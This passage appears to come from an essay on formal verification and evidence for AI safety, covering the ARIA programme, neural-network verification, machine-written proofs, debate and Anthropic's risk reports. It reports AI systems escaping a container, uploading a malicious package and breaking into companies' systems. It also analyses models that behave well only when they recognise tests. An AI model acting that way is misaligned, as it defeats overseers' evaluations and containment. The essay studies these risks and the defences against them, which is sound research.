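| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The modest certificate in the bottom row, with its better model, gives a much lower limit than the trillion-to-one certificate.

These are upper limits, and a wrong model needn't lead to disaster. If it does so only once in a thousand cases, the total risk in the top row is about one in 100,000. That is reassuring for a heater, but the estimate may be too optimistic for a powerful optimiser that picks the highest-scoring plan its verifier will accept. Plans that exploit a mistake in the model may score unusually well, and then the AI would tend to choose them.

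Dalrymple and colleagues recommend including this uncertainty in the guarantee by using many models. Suppose experts give 90 per cent probability to one model of a reservoir and 9 per cent to another, and keep 1 per cent for possibilities they haven't thought of. A plan that is safe only in the first model has an uncertified risk of up to 10 per cent. If the plan is safe in both, that limit falls to 1 per cent, though the AI will have fewer plans to choose from. A monitor that caught 99 out of every 100 model failures in time would reduce it to 0.01 per cent, which is still 100,000 times the certified risk of one in a billion.

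The 1 per cent for possibilities nobody has thought of has to come from judgement or from a record of how often similar models have failed, because no proof supplies it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge engineers had many collapses to learn from, but the developers of a very powerful AI may have no comparable record, and the failures needed to build one could be too harmful to accept.

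### From power grids to firewalls

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British research agency. In 2024, Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within proved limits. Leading AI models would help experts write a world model and specifications that people could audit. They would also search for proofs and help train a controller that was easy to verify. If the check on the main controller failed, a more cautious backup would take over.

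The programme aimed to show this working in at least one narrow area, such as a power grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also wanted the countries and companies building AI to agree to use the most powerful systems only with such guarantees. He thought they might agree if the work took less than 15 years and, in the meantime, earned more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would earn.

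ARIA changed course in November 2025, cancelling a competition in which it had been about to award £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought he would probably reject every applicant, because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the same abilities.

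A few months later ARIA also dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as grids and supply chains. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, these projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had allowed for the possibility that developers wouldn't make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that this was no longer possible. Projects already under way could finish.

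Ammann took over as director, and in her thesis of May 2026 she moves the £18 million to tools that help large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs. She calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" and concentrates on making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity, with £20 million for teams that build and verify critical software.

Most of the reasons for these changes concerned the pace of AI. Commercial models were improving too quickly for a separate machine-learning project to be worth the money, and risky models were already available. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and software projects deliver them faster than power-grid projects do. The doubt about international agreement was a judgement about politics. None of these documents reports that ARIA tried to build a gatekeeper and failed, or that it found grids impossible to model. The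 change of plan is therefore weak evidence for Dickson's view, although it also means the programme never tested the original idea.

Feasibility influenced the choice of cybersecurity. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks on code over a network involve a limited set of possible behaviours, which people can in principle describe completely. To keep the description manageable, ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, compromise a supplier or use physical leaks from the hardware. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime. The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI would be excluded, because it reached its victims through a software supplier.

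Even within these limits, ARIA warns in the call that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit real ones and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail. It therefore wants an independent team to attack each verified system for one week in every eight. In November 2026, ARIA was still inviting proposals from builders on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, and had not yet announced the funded teams there.

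## How much can be proved about neural networks and the software around them?

Engineers must model a power grid before they can prove anything about it, but a trained neural network is already a mathematical object. It consists of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, and its developers know every number in it. Proving a fact about its outputs therefore requires no model of the outside world. But there are too many cases to check, and the facts people can prove are seldom the ones they care about most.

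### A heater with two neurons

Suppose a small network controls the power of a heater. Its input x is the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than 20, and its output y is the power in kilowatts. Its two neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0:

- h₁ = ReLU(x + 2)
- h₂ = ReLU(x)
- y = 5 − h₁ + h₂

The wiring can carry 6 kilowatts, so the specification is that y never exceeds 6 while the room is between 18 and 22 degrees (x between −2 and 2).

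The simplest method of proof uses interval bounds, which are the lowest and highest values each neuron could have, worked out one step at a time. Here x + 2 is between 0 and 4, so h₁ is too, and h₂ is between 0 and 2. The power is highest if h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, which gives 5 − 0 + 2 = 7. It is lowest if h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 0, which gives 1. Since 7 is more than 6, the method fails to prove the rule.

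The network does obey the rule, and its power never goes above 5. h₁ is 0 only when the room is at 18 degrees, and h₂ is 2 only when it is at 22, so the two can't happen together. Interval bounds ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same temperature. One remedy is to split the range in half and treat each half separately:

| Room temperature | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on power |
|---|---|---|---|
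| 18 to 20 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 3 to 5 |
| 20 to 22 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |

Both halves stay below 6, which completes the proof for every temperature in the range.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in x instead of by two fixed numbers. In this range, h₁ always equals x + 2, and h₂ is never above the line (x + 2)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. The power is therefore at most 5 − (x + 2) + (x + 2)/2 = 4 − x/2, which is never more than 5 in this range, so no splitting is needed.

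Interval bounds get worse as networks get deeper. Suppose a and b are each between −1 and 1. One layer computes s = a + b and d = a − b, and the next computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which are a and b again. (This leaves out ReLU for simplicity.) The values are back where they started, but the interval bounds have doubled:

| Layers | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
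| 10 | −1 to 1 | −32 to 32 |
| 20 | −1 to 1 | −1,024 to 1,024 |
| 100 | −1 to 1 | about a quadrillion either way |

Straight-line bounds would be exact in this example, but they lose some accuracy at every ReLU whose input might be positive or negative. Splitting can recover all of the lost accuracy, but because each neuron is either on or off, a network with 300 neurons may have up to 2^300 combinations to check, a number with 91 digits.

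Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that no method is likely to avoid this problem altogether. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network gives a forbidden output for some allowed input is NP-complete, like the logic puzzle 3-SAT. Their proof turns such a puzzle into a network. If p, q and r are each 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "p or q or not r" becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(r − p − q), which gives 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each condition, the neurons add up to 0 exactly when all the conditions are true. (Extra neurons rule out inputs such as 0.5.) Anyone who could always tell quickly whether the total can reach 0 could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Like the results about arbitrary programs, this one concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier.

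### Thirteen tools and 467 networks

A yearly competition is a good measure of how far the tools have come. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026, when eleven teams took part, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Each question consisted of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a rule for the outputs and a time limit. A tool could answer that the rule always holds or give an input that breaks it.

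The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94 per cent, by proving the rule in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That is a high rate for an NP-complete problem, although the teams themselves vote on which sets of questions go into the main track. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | What a proof would establish |
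|---|---|---|
| Classifier for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | The same label for all inputs in a small region |
| Adviser that helps aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | Suitable advice for given ranges of five measurements |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label after small changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values |

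Most of the questions are about stability, meaning that a small change to the input doesn't change the answer. This matters because attackers can alter a picture of a stop sign too slightly for people to notice and still make a network misread it. But a stable network can still give wrong or harmful answers. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable, and so would be a chatbot that gave the same dangerous medical advice however a patient phrased the question. Each proof also covers only one example and small changes to it, so proofs about 200 photographs establish nothing about the next one.

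The sentence classifiers come closest to the systems people worry about. One is meant to recognise when users ask if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and tried to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the much larger language model in front of it, and the guarantee doesn't apply to new wordings that land outside the box.

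A few of the questions go further than stability. One set concerns networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems whose state consists of two to six numbers. The tool has to prove that the certificate allows no unsafe state, and that a system in an allowed state will remain in an allowed state at the next step. This is the same induction as in the first proof about the heater. It covers every state within the limits of the model, not just states near some examples. These networks have at most about 4,000 adjustable numbers.

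Networks trained to make their stability provable also tend to be less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one network in the competition classified about 83.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would stay right on 66 per cent of the pictures if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Networks trained in the ordinary way classify well over 90 per cent of these pictures correctly, but hardly any of their answers can be proved stable.

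The leading language models are far beyond what these tools can verify. Their developers mostly don't publish their size, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion adjustable numbers, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Language models are also transformers, and the vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers and classify only 60 per cent of pictures correctly, so the gap is wider than the difference in size suggests. Some of the competitors have begun to work on methods for larger language models. Even if a tool could handle a trillion numbers, somebody would still have to give it a rule about friendliness to check, and requiring the same answer after a small change to the input isn't such a rule.

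A proof about a network is only reliable if the verifier that produced it is correct, and verifiers make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, had 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which its developers created over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came second and had no results counted as incorrect. That is impressive for a program that a language model wrote, but it doesn't prove that the verifier is sound. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

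Rounding is another problem. The rules describe exact numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited precision, so an output very close to a limit may be on one side of it in exact arithmetic and on the other when a computer calculates it. In 2026 the organisers began to check counterexamples against the exact limits on the inputs, and to classify separately any whose outputs broke the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001. They acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but does not give borderline cases a single right answer.

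*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, is more hopeful. The speaker argues that formal methods can already be applied to language models and agents, and promises to certify properties such as the security of the code they write and the risk of catastrophic conversations. The speaker also claims that these certificates generalise better than benchmarks or testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. That would be useful, but a certificate about conversations would cover only a defined set of them, and nobody can make users keep to that set.

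### Proofs that use an explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation the numbers inside a network carry out. A verifier that uses this knowledge may have fewer cases to check. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) with very small transformers, which they trained to name the largest number in a list.

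Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 64^4 lists, about 17 million, would prove how accurate it is. With ten numbers, there would be more than a billion billion lists. But if a researcher finds that the network pays the most attention to the largest number and then copies that number to its output, the proof can compare numbers two at a time. This takes only 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, each checking whether the larger number gets enough extra attention. Where the margin is too small, the proof counts the affected lists as errors, so it guarantees that the network is right on at least a certain share of all lists.

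Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave higher guaranteed accuracy. The guarantee is more useful than most of those in the competition because it covers how often the network is right across all its inputs. It also tests the explanation, since a wrong one won't support a good bound on accuracy.

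The main obstacle is that every explanation leaves small errors that follow no pattern, and a short proof has to assume that they all push the result in the wrong direction. Suppose there are 100 such errors of up to 0.01 each. If their directions are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances build up in a network with many layers, much as interval bounds do, until the guarantee is useless.

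Later work extended the method to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five objects. Their explanation of how the networks work let them guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Also in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face. They found that one layer in effect estimates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle, which let them bound the layer's behaviour without checking every input. These are advances, but on tasks that a programmer could code in a line or two and that have a correct answer for every input.

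To prove something about a leading model in this way, researchers would first need a fairly complete explanation of it. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team stopped making such explanations its first aim. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would concentrate on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months, because complete explanations had turned out to be hard to get. The team has had more success with tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, though it doesn't yet trust them as a main safeguard. This suggests that some of the people best placed to supply complete explanations don't expect to have them soon, though it doesn't show that compact proofs of large models are impossible.

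### A crash test for every possible file

Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had also worked on the compact proofs, helped produce a much larger set of proofs about ordinary software in 2026. Programmers write such software in languages with exact rules, and its parts usually have separate jobs, so a verifier has far more structure to use than in a trained network.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which Anthropic carried out with Theorem, a formal methods company. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test sends its inputs to a particular entry point in a code library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications that require the code not to crash on any input under 64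 megabytes, rather than just on the inputs tried. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

Claude then wrote the proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, using the language of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

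People could hardly have done this by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the original proof of seL4, the small operating-system kernel, at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, 180 million lines of proof would take 18,000 person-years. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because machine-written proofs may be much longer than necessary, and the seL4 team proved that their kernel meets its specification, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash.

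The attempts were useful even when they failed. If some input can crash a program, it is impossible to prove the program crash-free, and the point where the proof breaks down often shows where the fault is. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, and prepared fixes. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Attackers often exploit such faults to take over a computer.

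The proofs apply to the compiled program, the machine instructions that a processor runs. This is an advantage over a proof about the code a programmer writes, which assumes that the compiler translates that code correctly. The proofs also cover supporting code that ends up in the compiled program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports two faults, one of them in such code.

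Still, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only the chosen entry points and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones have other processors, so they run a different compiled version of the same library. Threads, which let a program do several things at once, are another limit. Two threads with only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a fault may appear in just one of them.

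"No crash" is also a narrow property. In these proofs it means that the program exits normally, without misusing memory or failing a built-in check. An online shop could show customers each other's orders without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about faults like this, where software breaks a rule that its developers had in mind but may never have written down. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. A stronger specification can rule some of them out, but somebody has to write it first. For zlib, a compression method, a published standard already existed, and OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version follows it.

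### Three million lines about private messages

Google DeepMind published a stronger kind of result in November 2026. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that a group of AI agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to the machine instructions. The agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean.

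Experts had long studied the design of Signal's encryption, but a small programming mistake can weaken a sound design. A proof that covers the machine instructions can rule out such mistakes in the code it applies to. Such a proof also addresses the program's purpose, which the proofs that software won't crash mostly don't.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 6.5 million lines, and explains that the agents worked on a small program built to exercise Signal's code for two-person conversations, not Signal's whole library. Proofs about encryption usually assume that an attacker can't solve some hard mathematical problem, and they can't stop a recipient from showing your messages to somebody else.

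### What cheap proofs are good for

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker catches anything they make up. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. He also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. This was too optimistic, since seven months later Lean accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

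For AI safety, the most promising programs to verify are those that stand between a model and everything else. A container limits a program to approved files and connections. A monitor inspects what a model is about to do and blocks certain actions. People can write both by hand and specify what each should do. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* also proposes verifying operating systems, the software for training and running AI, and proof checkers. ARIA's funding for critical software goes to this type of work. Verified proof checkers would matter more as AIs write more of the proofs.

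*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* quotes a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AIs as saying, "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot." SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. If a model could exploit a fault in it, many other precautions would fail too, so a proof that SSH has no such fault would be very valuable to anyone relying on those precautions. The essay still compares the defence as a whole to Swiss cheese, even if one layer has no holes.

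As proofs get easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, asked a Claude model to write a formal description of some of Anthropic's own software. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. They think this is an excellent way to find bugs but doesn't establish that the software is correct, because the same model chose both the description and the properties. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the simpler point that you can't verify a property until you have stated it. In TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time, "at most one traffic light is ever green" takes one line, but nobody has a way to write "the lights treat pedestrians decently".

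The incident with Claude Mythos 5 shows that a proof's usefulness depends on which property is proved. The model got onto the internet because of a configuration error. A proof that the container always enforces its configuration would have remained valid but would not have helped, because the configuration allowed the connection. If the developers had instead tried to prove that no traffic could leave the practice network, they would have failed, and the failure might have revealed the error before the exercise began.

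For the same reason, the label "formally verified" isn't very informative. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by the phrase, and that hearing it about a system doesn't give him much confidence that the system is correct. He is still optimistic about formal verification, which he thinks AI has brought into the mainstream.

In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of experts in formal methods. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey examined whether these methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. That seems the right question to put to such experts, because their tools were made for infrastructure. But it is much narrower than whether the AI itself is friendly.

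Verifying the software around a network does not verify the network's aims. For example, a hospital might use an AI to advise doctors on prescriptions. Its engineers might prove that the computers load the right network, do the arithmetic correctly and keep patients' records secret. If training had biased the network towards one company's drugs, all of these proofs would still hold, but the advice would be biased.

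A verified monitor could still block any prescription above the maximum dose listed in a table, whatever network produced it. But the doctor also reads the network's explanations, and no such table exists for checking whether an explanation is honest.

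## Is a proof needed, or would weaker evidence be enough?

A hospital that can't prove its prescribing AI is unbiased can still try it on thousands of old patient records. People who think this isn't enough for a powerful AI may mean either of two things. In a 2019 discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah separated them:

- It would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial.
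- Building it without such a proof leads almost inevitably to catastrophe.

The claim that building an unproved AI is reckless is a judgement about which risks are acceptable, while the claim that it would probably end in disaster is a prediction. If an unproved AI had a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, most people would call it reckless to build, even though humanity would survive 19 times out of 20. Goertzel's criticism of the "Scary Idea" was directed at the prediction, so it leaves the judgement mostly unaffected.

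Shah was unsure about the first claim, since powerful AI might reduce other dangers, and he rejected the second. As he reconstructed it, the argument for the second claim was that powerful AI will change the world too much for a neutral outcome to be plausible, that very bad outcomes are far more likely than very good ones because human values are fragile, and that only a proof could exclude all the bad ones. He would probably have agreed if the only way to build an AI were to write a utility function and give it to a perfect maximiser, but he thought developers had many other options.

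It is hard to find anyone who has defended the prediction in full. The closest statement found was Yudkowsky's, in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". He meant proofs that an AI's goals survive self-modification, which are much narrower than a proof that the AI does good. Even with them, he thought the AI only "might work".

Nobody in the discussion expected a proof that an AI would be beneficial. One participant wanted theorems about narrower matters, such as limits on certain errors in learning, that would rule out disaster when combined with a few very plausible assumptions. Another pointed out that people can easily make mistakes when turning "beneficial" into a formula. Researchers could trust the formula only after many of them had looked for flaws and found none, and they could look for flaws in the AI itself instead.

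### Three billion tests without a failure

The limit on the self-driving car's failure rate came from a general rule. If each of n independent tests fails with probability p, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

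| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Developers can run thousands of tests at once, so even the three billion runs in the bottom row are feasible if a one-minute test is long enough. But the security exercises in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems took at least ten hours each, and three billion runs of that length would add up to more than three million years of running time.

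As with the car, the rule works only if real use resembles the tests. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky compared ideal testing to drawing from a barrel. After 1,000 successful draws, he would trust the next one to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. That is a fair estimate for a single draw, though the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about three in 1,000. But 10,000 runs in a simulation followed by one in the real world are not 10,001 draws from the same barrel. He expected a superintelligence to change many things that nobody could vary in earlier tests, and he doubted that statistical testing could give even 90 per cent confidence in such a system.

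The calculation fails more directly if the AI can recognise tests. Suppose an AI does harm in 1 per cent of real cases but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does 999 times in 1,000. It then fails one test in 100,000, so it has a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If it passes them all, the rule would put its failure rate below 0.03 per cent, but the true rate in use is 33 times that limit. More tests of the same kind would mostly measure how well the AI recognises them.

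Even when AI systems are honest, estimating how often they fail requires deciding what counts as a trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for break-ins by Claude models. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, which makes four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, and neither applies to a customer who gives Claude a task unlike any in either set.

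### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, is looking for something between a test and a proof, called a heuristic argument. Such an argument estimates how often a network will do something by following the calculation inside it, and new information can overturn the estimate. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022. Its main rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to.

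Suppose a network gives a dangerous answer only when two internal signals are on together, and each is on for one input in 1,000. A proof that uses only these facts can't show that the chance of a dangerous answer is below one in 1,000, because the signals might always come on together. A heuristic argument multiplies the two probabilities to get an estimate of one in a million. If a researcher then discovers a third signal that is on for one input in 10,000 and always switches on both others, the estimate rises to about one in 10,000.

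This would avoid the main obstacle to compact proofs, which have to assume that all the small unexplained errors in a network add up in the same direction. It could also help with systems that recognise when they are being tested, because the calculation that produces the bad behaviour is in the network even if nobody has triggered that behaviour. However, nobody can be sure they have found every connection. In the example, the first estimate was too low by a factor of 100, and nobody could have known this from the arithmetic.

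The results so far concern small systems. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small language models would produce outputs too rare to see in ordinary sampling. They tested two kinds of method, and both did better than plain sampling. Searching for inputs likely to cause the output worked better than extrapolating from the network's internal activity, the method closer to a heuristic argument.

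ARC's hopes also depend on networks having no unexplained coincidences. In February 2025 Neyman published a precise conjecture of this kind about random circuits and a property too unlikely to plausibly arise by chance. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a short explanation that a fast program can check, while almost no random circuit has an explanation that would pass the check. Later that year he reported that ARC had reorganised its work around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computing time.

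That is a sensible target because anyone can measure whether a method meets it, but methods are still far from meeting it for a leading language model. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. All have fewer than 1,500 adjustable numbers, and ARC offered them as a challenge because it could not yet fully explain the larger ones.

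### Two AIs and 1,024 invoices

Another approach is debate, in which two AIs check each other in front of a judge who is weaker than either. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018.

Suppose an AI adds up 1,024 invoices, a second AI disputes the total, and the judge has time to check only one addition. The first AI gives its running total after 512 invoices. If the second AI disputes that figure too, the supposed mistake is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After ten rounds of halving, a single addition remains for the judge to check. An honest challenger can always steer the debate to a mistake if the total was wrong, while a dishonest challenger who disputes a correct total ends up disputing a correct sum and loses.

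Early theorems about debate let both sides use unlimited computing power. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved a more practical version, in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of work beyond the original task, even if the dishonest side can do exponentially more.

The invoices are an easy case, because the honest AI can find the mistake. A dishonest AI might instead break its argument into 100 claims, one of them false, so that neither AI can tell which. The honest AI may then know that something is wrong but be unable to say where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2025 by having the second AI estimate the probability that each claim is true. If it gives all 100 claims 99 per cent and treats them as independent, the  probability that the whole argument is right is only 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. The AI making the argument can raise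 that figure only by showing that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Slightly low probability estimates could undermine a sound 100-step argument in the same way. The theorem therefore covers only questions with an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the probabilities. On those questions, an honest AI can win with computing power similar to its opponent's.

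These theorems assume that both sides play the debate game well. Somebody still has to show that training produces good players and that the judge gets the last small question right. That question might be a sum, which the judge can check, but it might also be whether a sentence would mislead a frightened patient. Honest answers also don't guarantee good actions. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute addressed some of this in 2025 by sketching an argument that an AI trained by debate would not sabotage a company's research. The argument needs four claims: the AI has become good at the debate game, being good at it implies being mostly honest (the claim the theorems mainly address), the AI stays honest while in use, and the work can tolerate some errors.

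### Eight claims about Claude

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Railway and nuclear regulators have asked for safety cases for decades. The evidence can include theorems, tests, records of past failures and expert judgement, so a safety case is only as strong as its weakest essential part.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues applied something like this to the company's own models. They put the risk that the models' misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also judged significant sabotage unlikely, but warned that Anthropic might be overconfident because models can recognise when they are being tested.

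Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims. Three of them are that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

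Several lines of evidence can strengthen such an argument, but much less if they share an assumption. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment in four ways: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these models, and an assessment of the finished ones. Two of the four support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". To use invented numbers, suppose somebody starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model is fine. Four independent, reassuring lines reduce the suspicion to 0.3 per cent. If all four depend on one assumption, such as that a misaligned model would reveal itself when examined, they count as one, and the suspicion falls only to about 8 per cent.

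*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of this argument. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the report's unpublished version also made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

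The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers attribute the low risk to the models' limited capabilities, so their assurance will no longer hold once those limits are gone, and Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

METR's reviews of another section, on the danger of AI automating AI research, support the same point. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion. In the autumn, with much better access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

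Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can verify claims like these yet. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. They can already do this with a machine-checked proof, which is mostly not true of a safety case.

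A safety case also has to be able to stop development when it doesn't provide enough assurance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that its current safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide that assurance. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, defended the change as necessary flexibility. Companies sometimes slow down anyway. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the incidents of 2026.

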